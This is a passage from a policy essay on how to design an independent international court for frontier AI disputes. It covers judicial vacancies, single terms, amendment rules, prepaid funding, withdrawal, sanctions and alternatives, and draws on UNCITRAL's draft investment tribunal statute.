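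Finke would also end the whole agreement after five years unless its members had agreed on conditions for relaxing the limits or chose to extend it for two more years. As with the Central American court's ten-year treaty, a state that wanted to be free of the agreement could refuse to extend it. Finke suggests a smaller group of members could make the decision if unanimity looked unlikely. But if that group were the United States and China, either could still refuse to agree.

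## Which design features would keep a court for frontier AI disputes independent?

The drafters of an AI court could draw on governments' current negotiations over a standing court for investment disputes. Since 2017, a working group of the UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) has been looking for better ways to settle disputes between foreign investors and their host governments. Most of these disputes now go to arbitrators appointed for a single case.

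Like a permanent tribunal for investment disputes, a court for frontier AI disputes needs rules on who fills an empty seat, who pays the judges and what happens when a member leaves. The stakes differ, because a government that loses an investment case usually has to pay money, while one that loses an AI case could lose a military advantage. The current text for the investment tribunal is UNCITRAL's *Draft statute of a permanent tribunal for international investment disputes* (2025). Governments went through parts of it in Vienna in March 2026, according to UNCITRAL's *Report of Working Group III on the work of its fifty-fourth session* (2026). Square brackets mark the points they haven't settled, and they plan to return to the text in January 2027.

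### Seats that can't stay empty

The WTO's Appellate Body and the SADC Tribunal stopped functioning because of empty seats, which is good evidence that an AI court would need protection against vacancies. The simplest protection is a holdover clause like the ECOWAS Court's, which keeps judges in office until they are replaced. But if appointments require consensus, one government can prolong an ally's term by blocking a successor, and the clause doesn't help when a judge dies or resigns.

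Reserve judges would replace judges who died or resigned. Governments could elect three reserves along with nine judges, and a reserve would take over any seat that had been empty for three months. The court would have to pay reserves a retainer and stop them from working for AI companies while they waited. If governments blocked appointments for long enough, the court would run out of reserves too.

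If governments missed a deadline for filling a seat, an outside authority could fill it. For example, after six months the president of the International Court of Justice could choose a judge from a list of screened candidates. The WTO's Director-General already has a similar power over panels, but a panel hears only one dispute. Filling a nine-year seat would be a greater power, and a leading state might pressure the official who held it.

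UNCITRAL's draft relies mainly on making judges easier to elect. A candidate needs the support of two-thirds of the members voting and more than half of all members, so no single state has a veto. Judges must finish cases that began before their terms ended, but the draft has no general rule keeping judges in office until they are replaced, and no outside authority to appoint new ones. Half the members could also block an election by staying away, because more than half must attend. The draft prevents this for most other decisions by letting the members who come to the next meeting decide, even if most stay away again.

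The draft contains the beginnings of a reserve bench. A committee screens candidates and publishes a list of suitable ones, and the tribunal's president and vice-president can add people from that list to the panel for a particular case. But they can do this only if both sides ask, and a government trying to paralyse the court would not ask. An AI treaty could waive that requirement when the court is short of judges.

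### Single long terms

The evidence for banning second terms is also fairly strong, because judges in Strasbourg favoured their own governments less after the ban. UNCITRAL's draft bans reappointment and suggests nine-year terms, with half of the first judges serving only six years so that the whole bench doesn't leave at once. Wolters Kluwer's *2025 in Review* reports that governments generally support longer, non-renewable terms.

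The drawback is that governments can't keep an excellent judge or drop a poor one. This may matter more for AI disputes than for investment disputes, because a judge elected in 2027 would serve until 2036, and the technology could be very different by then. A six-year term would bring in judges with newer knowledge sooner, but more judges would be looking for their next job.

A judge's next job might be at an AI company, so the treaty should probably ban judges from working for one for several years after they leave the court, and pay them a pension in the meantime. The investment draft has a similar rule for the people who screen candidates. They can't become judges, or appear before the tribunal as lawyers or experts, until some years after leaving the committee.

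A single term protects a judge only if governments can't remove her before it ends. Larsson and colleagues report that at most international courts, only the other judges can remove a judge. UNCITRAL's draft requires three-quarters of them to agree. On a bench of nine, six of the other eight would have to vote against her, so any three could keep her in office, even if she deserved to be removed.

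UNCITRAL's draft also keeps judges out of cases involving their own countries. Larsson and colleagues cite research finding that judges at the International Court of Justice tended to favour their home states and states with similar politics and economies. Another study found that Appellate Body members leaned towards their home states, though mainly in cases involving the United States.

In a dispute between the United States and China, excluding American and Chinese judges would remove those most likely to know the two countries' laws and AI laboratories. The court could instead seat one judge from each country, and their biases might cancel out, but each government would probably have an ally in the private deliberations. Exclusion seems safer if the court can get technical knowledge from other sources.

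### Two procedures for changing the rules

An AI treaty needs a slow procedure for changing the court and a fast one for changing technical limits. If the same procedure covers both, either the limits go out of date or the judges' protections become easy to remove. The East African amendments show how quickly a few governments can rewrite a court's rules.

A technical update can narrow the court's jurisdiction just as an amendment would. Suppose the court can hear disputes about any training run above 10²⁴ operations. If members raise the threshold to 10²⁶, the court can no longer hear disputes about runs between the two figures, even though the article on jurisdiction is unchanged.

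The treaty could let the fast procedure change the threshold by at most a factor of ten each year, and only for runs that start afterwards. Raising the threshold from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ would then take two votes a year apart, and the coalition would have to hold together for both. If members discovered that a much smaller run was dangerous and needed to lower the threshold a hundredfold at once, a separate emergency procedure could allow that for a few months.

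Governments at UNCITRAL are facing a version of this problem. Under the draft, every member must ratify an amendment before it takes effect. In March, some delegates said amendments should instead bind only the members that accept them. That could work for an amendment that adds a new type of dispute, but hardly for one that changes the length of a judge's term, which has to be the same for everyone.

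The delegates also asked the UNCITRAL secretariat to draft several options on jurisdiction. Under one, the members' governing body could stop the tribunal from hearing certain disputes over contracts or national laws. Some delegates doubted whether that body should be able to change jurisdiction, because companies and governments that had already agreed to use the tribunal wouldn't be able to predict which disputes it would hear.

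### Overrides that apply only to later cases

The NAFTA governments issued a binding interpretation while the *Loewen* case was under way. UNCITRAL's draft would allow the same, because any joint interpretation by the members "shall be binding on the Panel", with no exception for pending cases. An AI treaty could instead require judges to apply the rules in force when the disputed conduct took place.

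This would stop governments from rescuing a state on trial, but it could also protect a dangerous project that the old rules allowed. Suppose a company starts a 60-day training run on 1 March, when the limit covers only a model's initial training. On 1 April the member states decide that later improvements count too. The judges shouldn't punish the company for what it did in March, but they could order it to follow the new rule from April.

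NAFTA provides good evidence of the problem but little evidence about whether this solution would work. Governments could still cite a new interpretation as evidence of what the old rule had always meant, and that might persuade a judge.

### Prepaid money

Governments at UNCITRAL want the investment tribunal to be funded mainly by user fees. Until it had enough cases, members would pay much of the budget in proportion to their UN contributions. Some delegates wanted the fees to go into the general budget, so that judges would not receive money directly from the parties before them.

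User fees would be a poor way to fund an AI court. If the court cost $40 million a year and heard two cases, each case would have to bring in $20 million. In a year without cases, the court would have no income. Small states might not be able to afford to file a complaint, and judges would have a reason to encourage more complaints.

A prepaid fund like the Caribbean court's would avoid this. That court's experience is encouraging, but it is only one court and a relatively cheap one. Founders who didn't want to pay for a permanent endowment could start with a reserve worth three years' spending, which would cost much less but protect the court for less time.

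Making the court part of the United Nations would not solve the funding problem. The working group on the investment tribunal held the first day of its March meeting informally and without interpreters because the UN in Vienna was short of cash. Governments haven't decided whether that tribunal should belong to the UN.

### Leaving without escaping

A state that leaves an AI treaty should still have to answer for what it did as a member. Suppose a government secretly trains a prohibited model in March, gives notice of withdrawal in April, and leaves in August. Other countries discover the training run in October. Under UNCITRAL's draft rule, the court could continue only with cases that had begun before the withdrawal took effect, so it couldn't hear this one. A rule like the International Criminal Court's on crimes committed before withdrawal would allow the court to hear it.

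Governments at UNCITRAL also disagree about how much notice a state should have to give before leaving. Investors might rush to file claims before the state leaves if the notice period is long. But if it is 30 to 60 days, an investor might still be in a compulsory waiting period when the state leaves, and lose the chance to sue.

An AI treaty could let a state leave but keep the court's jurisdiction over what the state did before leaving. The limits on training could end after the four months that Finke recommends, and the court could keep its jurisdiction for another five years. The leading states could then respond quickly to a new competitor without escaping a case. The evidence that keeping jurisdiction works is mixed, because Duterte's trial depended on a later government's willingness to arrest him.

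The treaty could go further and bar a state from withdrawing until any pending case ends. In his survey of treaties, Finke describes a similar rule in the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, under which a state at war can't complete its withdrawal until the conflict is over. But rivals could stop a member from leaving by filing one case after another, so the court would need a deadline for deciding them.

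### A seat, banks and computers beyond one state's reach

The American sanctions on the International Criminal Court show that a hostile government can put pressure on judges through their banks and software suppliers. An AI court would be more exposed, because it might store its evidence on computers from the companies it was judging. Before any dispute arose, it would need its own servers, a second site in another country, and agreements with banks and a central bank.

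These protections would cost more than ordinary commercial services and might work less well. They would also give the host state some power over the court, even if that state had no frontier AI industry. A second site would reduce that power, because the judges could move there.

Legal immunity costs less but gives the court less protection. In March, delegates at UNCITRAL asked for a text giving judges and the chief administrator the same immunity as diplomats, partly to protect them from threats and intimidation. A government outside the treaty would have no duty to respect that immunity. The delegates also recognised that sanctions on banks could stop a willing member from paying its contribution, and thought the members could consider this before punishing it for paying late.

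The evidence that judges need this kind of protection is recent but strong. There is much less evidence that any available protection would be enough, since the International Criminal Court is still trying to replace its banking arrangements.

### The court's own experts

If the judges can't read a data centre's logs, they will depend on experts hired by the two governments in the dispute. Permanent technical staff would let them check the evidence themselves. UNCITRAL's draft requires judges to know international law and dispute settlement but has no rule on experts appointed by the court, perhaps because the parties in investment cases usually bring their own.

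Relatively few people could serve as the court's experts, and many of them will have worked for AI companies in the leading states. If their reports decide cases, governments will try to influence who gets hired. The experts would therefore need fixed terms and limits on later employment, as judges do, and both sides would need a chance to challenge their reports.

The questions judges ask a court's in-house experts also matter. Finke considers asking an expert council how likely AI is to cause human extinction over, say, 25 years, and thinks governments could easily disagree with how the council weighed the risks. Judges would be safer asking how many operations a computing cluster performed or whether someone had altered its records. There is little direct evidence that in-house experts make judges more independent, because research on judges has concentrated on their terms of office and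 on governments' preferences.

### A test with twelve states

This example uses invented numbers. Twelve states join an AI treaty, and two of them, A and B, hold most of the world's frontier capacity. The treaty creates a court of nine judges with single nine-year terms. Three terms end next year and three more end every three years after that. The court needs at least five judges in office to work. It costs $40 million a year, of which A and B each pay 30%.

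Suppose state A loses a case and then refuses to accept any new judge. If appointments require consensus and there is no holdover clause, the court will have six judges the next year and three after four years, so it will stop working.

If electing a judge takes eight of the twelve states' votes, A needs four allies to block an election. Even if B sides with A, the other ten states can still fill the seats. UNCITRAL's two-thirds rule would also require eight votes if all twelve states voted. If A did find four allies, a holdover clause would keep the current judges in place until an outside authority could replace them.

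Nine of the court's twelve member states might try to stop it from hearing disputes about attacks on data centres. If amendments take eight votes, they succeed. If amendments take ten, the other three states can block the change, but an election in one of them could produce the tenth vote. UNCITRAL's four-fifths rule would also require ten votes, and all twelve states would then have to ratify the change.

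The nine states could also raise the limit on training runs, though a cap on technical updates would slow them down. Or they could cut the court's budget. A rule that keeps last year's funding when members can't agree wouldn't prevent this, because the nine can agree on a smaller budget. The court would need a rule that budget cuts also require ten votes.

The nine states could also wait and elect new judges, which takes eight votes. They could choose three next year and three more three years later. Those six would be a majority of the nine judges and might interpret the court's jurisdiction narrowly, without any amendment.

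The most serious weakness in the design is that the low voting threshold, which stops one state from emptying the bench, also lets a large coalition fill it with allies. Staggered terms slow the coalition down, and independent screening would keep out its least qualified candidates. Raising the threshold to ten would let the other three states block the coalition's candidates, but elections would fail more often, leaving more appointments to the outside authority.

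**If A leaves and sanctions the judges**, the court loses A's $12 million a year. Ignoring interest and inflation, a $120 million reserve would replace that money for ten years, or both leading states' contributions for five. If the court's banks and servers are outside A's reach, it can keep paying its staff and finish the case against A.

But A probably won't obey the judgment, and the judges may still lose their credit cards and their access to A's companies. The treaty's limits now restrict B but not A, so B has a strong reason to leave as well. If B leaves, the ten remaining states could have an independent court with almost nothing to judge.

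| Feature | A blocks appointments | Nine states try to narrow jurisdiction | A leaves and sanctions judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight votes to elect a judge | Holds unless A finds four allies | Fails, because the nine can choose most of the bench within four years | Holds if enough candidates will risk sanctions |
| Holdover, reserves and an outside authority | Holds even if A finds four allies | No help | Can replace judges who resign |
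| Ten votes to amend the statute | Not tested | Holds by one vote | Can't keep A in the treaty |
| Cap on technical updates | Not tested | Slows the nine down | No help |
| Prepaid reserve | Not tested | Helps only if the nine can't redirect it | Replaces A's share for ten years |
| Jurisdiction over earlier conduct | Not tested | Holds unless the nine can amend it | Lets the court rule but can't make A obey |
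| Independent seat, banks and servers | Not tested | No help | Keep the court running but don't fully protect the judges |

### Would the leading states join?

State A has good reasons to refuse to join this court. Most cases will probably be against A or B, because they train most of the powerful models. The other ten states, which are likely to bring those cases, have more than enough votes to elect every judge even if A and B both object.

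Mondaq's *Investment Arbitration* makes a similar complaint about the investment tribunal. It objects that governments, usually the defendants in these disputes, would choose all the judges, while investors would have no equivalent role. If that is unfair to a company with money at stake, A can reasonably say the AI court would be unfair to a country with its security at stake.

A might also think it doesn't need a court, because it can watch B's data centres with satellites and threaten to abandon the limits if B cheats. The court would matter most to A in a crisis, when A would be least willing to let foreign judges decide what it could do. If A expects to disobey the court then, it may prefer not to join, to avoid being condemned for disobeying.

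Founders may therefore have to choose between protecting the court and getting the leading states to join. Suppose there is a 40% chance that both leading states join a well-protected court, and a 90% chance that the limits hold if they do. For a weaker court, suppose the chances are 80% and 60%. The overall chance of success is then 36% with the well-protected court and 48% with the weaker one. The well-protected court would be the better choice only if the chance of both states joining it were above about 53%.

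Governments at UNCITRAL seem to take this problem seriously even when only investment is at stake. They are drafting plans for an appeal tribunal without promising to join it. In March, some delegates thought that giving the tribunal broad exclusive jurisdiction could deter states from joining. Others worried that governments would have less reason to join if non-members could use it anyway.

They also disagreed about how many states should have to join before the tribunal could open. Some suggested 10 to 30, so that it could start soon and attract more members. Others wanted 60, 75 or more, because a small early group, perhaps from one region, could otherwise choose the judges and amend the statute before most countries had joined. For an AI court, which states had joined would matter more than how many. Requiring both A and B to ratify would let either delay the court, but would prevent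 it from opening without any important parties to judge.

Negotiations have been slow (IISD's *UNCITRAL Working Group III Advances ISDS Reform but Progress Remains Slow*). Governments have found it easier to agree on a body that gives advice than on one that can rule against them. In July 2026 they finalised the statute of an advisory centre for investment disputes (UN Information Service's *UNCITRAL advances dispute settlement and digital trade work at its 59th session*). Two months later, delegates met in Vietnam for talks that were due to cover both the permanent tribunal and a separate appeal tribunal (VietnamPlus' *Vietnam hosts UNCITRAL Working Group III intersessional meeting for first time*).

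The leading states might accept an independent court if they feared each other's AI enough, because their rivals couldn't control its judges either.

A would also give up much less under some protections than others. A holdover clause, a prepaid reserve, the court's own experts and a ban on changing the rules during a case would protect A against B's interference as well as B against A's. A would give up more by losing its veto over judges, accepting a long notice period or letting the court rule on attacks against data centres. Founders who have to drop some protections should drop these first.

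They could also replace the veto with a weaker power. Suppose an independent committee proposes twelve candidates for three seats, and A and B can each strike three. The twelve members then choose from the six or more who remain. Each leading state can remove the candidates it distrusts most, but even together they can't leave the seats empty. A would still have to trust the committee, so the treaty would need to protect the committee from pressure too.

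### Four alternatives to a full court

**Ad hoc arbitration** requires less of the leading states, since each would choose one arbitrator. Research cited by Larsson and colleagues found that, in investment arbitration, arbitrators appointed by one of the parties wrote 94% of the dissents and never dissented against the interest of the party that appointed them. If the same happened in AI disputes, the third arbitrator would often decide the case. A and B would have to agree on that person or let an outside authority choose.

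Arbitration has no permanent bench for a hostile state to empty, and one tribunal's mistake doesn't have to bind the next. But choosing arbitrators takes time, and a large training run could be over before they met. A list of arbitrators who had already passed security checks would help, though it would bring back some of a standing court's costs and disputes over appointments.

**A council of states** is the easiest arrangement for A and B to accept, especially if they control it. It can also impose sanctions or negotiate a compromise, which judges are poorly placed to do. But if A can veto findings against itself, other states would learn little about A's compliance from the council's decisions.

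**A court with narrow jurisdiction** could decide only whether a state had broken a technical limit or unlawfully refused an inspection, leaving a council to choose the response. Many governments at UNCITRAL likewise want to limit the investment tribunal to disputes under investment treaties, at least at first. Some also oppose letting states sue each other there, because such cases could politicise the election of judges. An AI court would have that problem from the start, but governments would have less reason to fight over its judges if those judges had less to decide.

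The drawback of a narrow court is that no judge would rule on an attack against a data centre. The court could still influence such a dispute, because the attacker would have more trouble justifying the attack if the court found that the data centre had stayed within the limit.

Governments could also accept a court in stages. Paine's *Control Mechanisms in Multilateral Investment Tribunals* describes plans that would let states join a standing appeal body for investment disputes without accepting a new lower court. An AI treaty could similarly let a state accept rulings on technical limits before accepting any others.

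**A trial period** would let the leading states test the court before committing for longer. If all twelve states have to agree to renew the court, any one of them can close it, as any member state of the Central American court could. If the court instead continues unless eight states vote to close it, any five can keep it open. UNCITRAL's delegates decided that the investment tribunal's statute needed no termination clause.

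Finke warns that a fixed end date for AI limits could encourage companies to prepare for faster development and lobby against renewal. Judges might also become more cautious as a vote on their court approached. Renewal by default would weaken these pressures but not remove them, because opponents would need eight votes instead of one. A or B could still leave on its own.

A court with narrow jurisdiction, a seven-year trial period and renewal by default looks like the most promising compromise. The leading states would give up less at the start, and founders could still protect the judges with single terms, reserves and prepaid funding. If both leading states were still members after seven years, ten votes could extend the court's jurisdiction to attacks on data centres.
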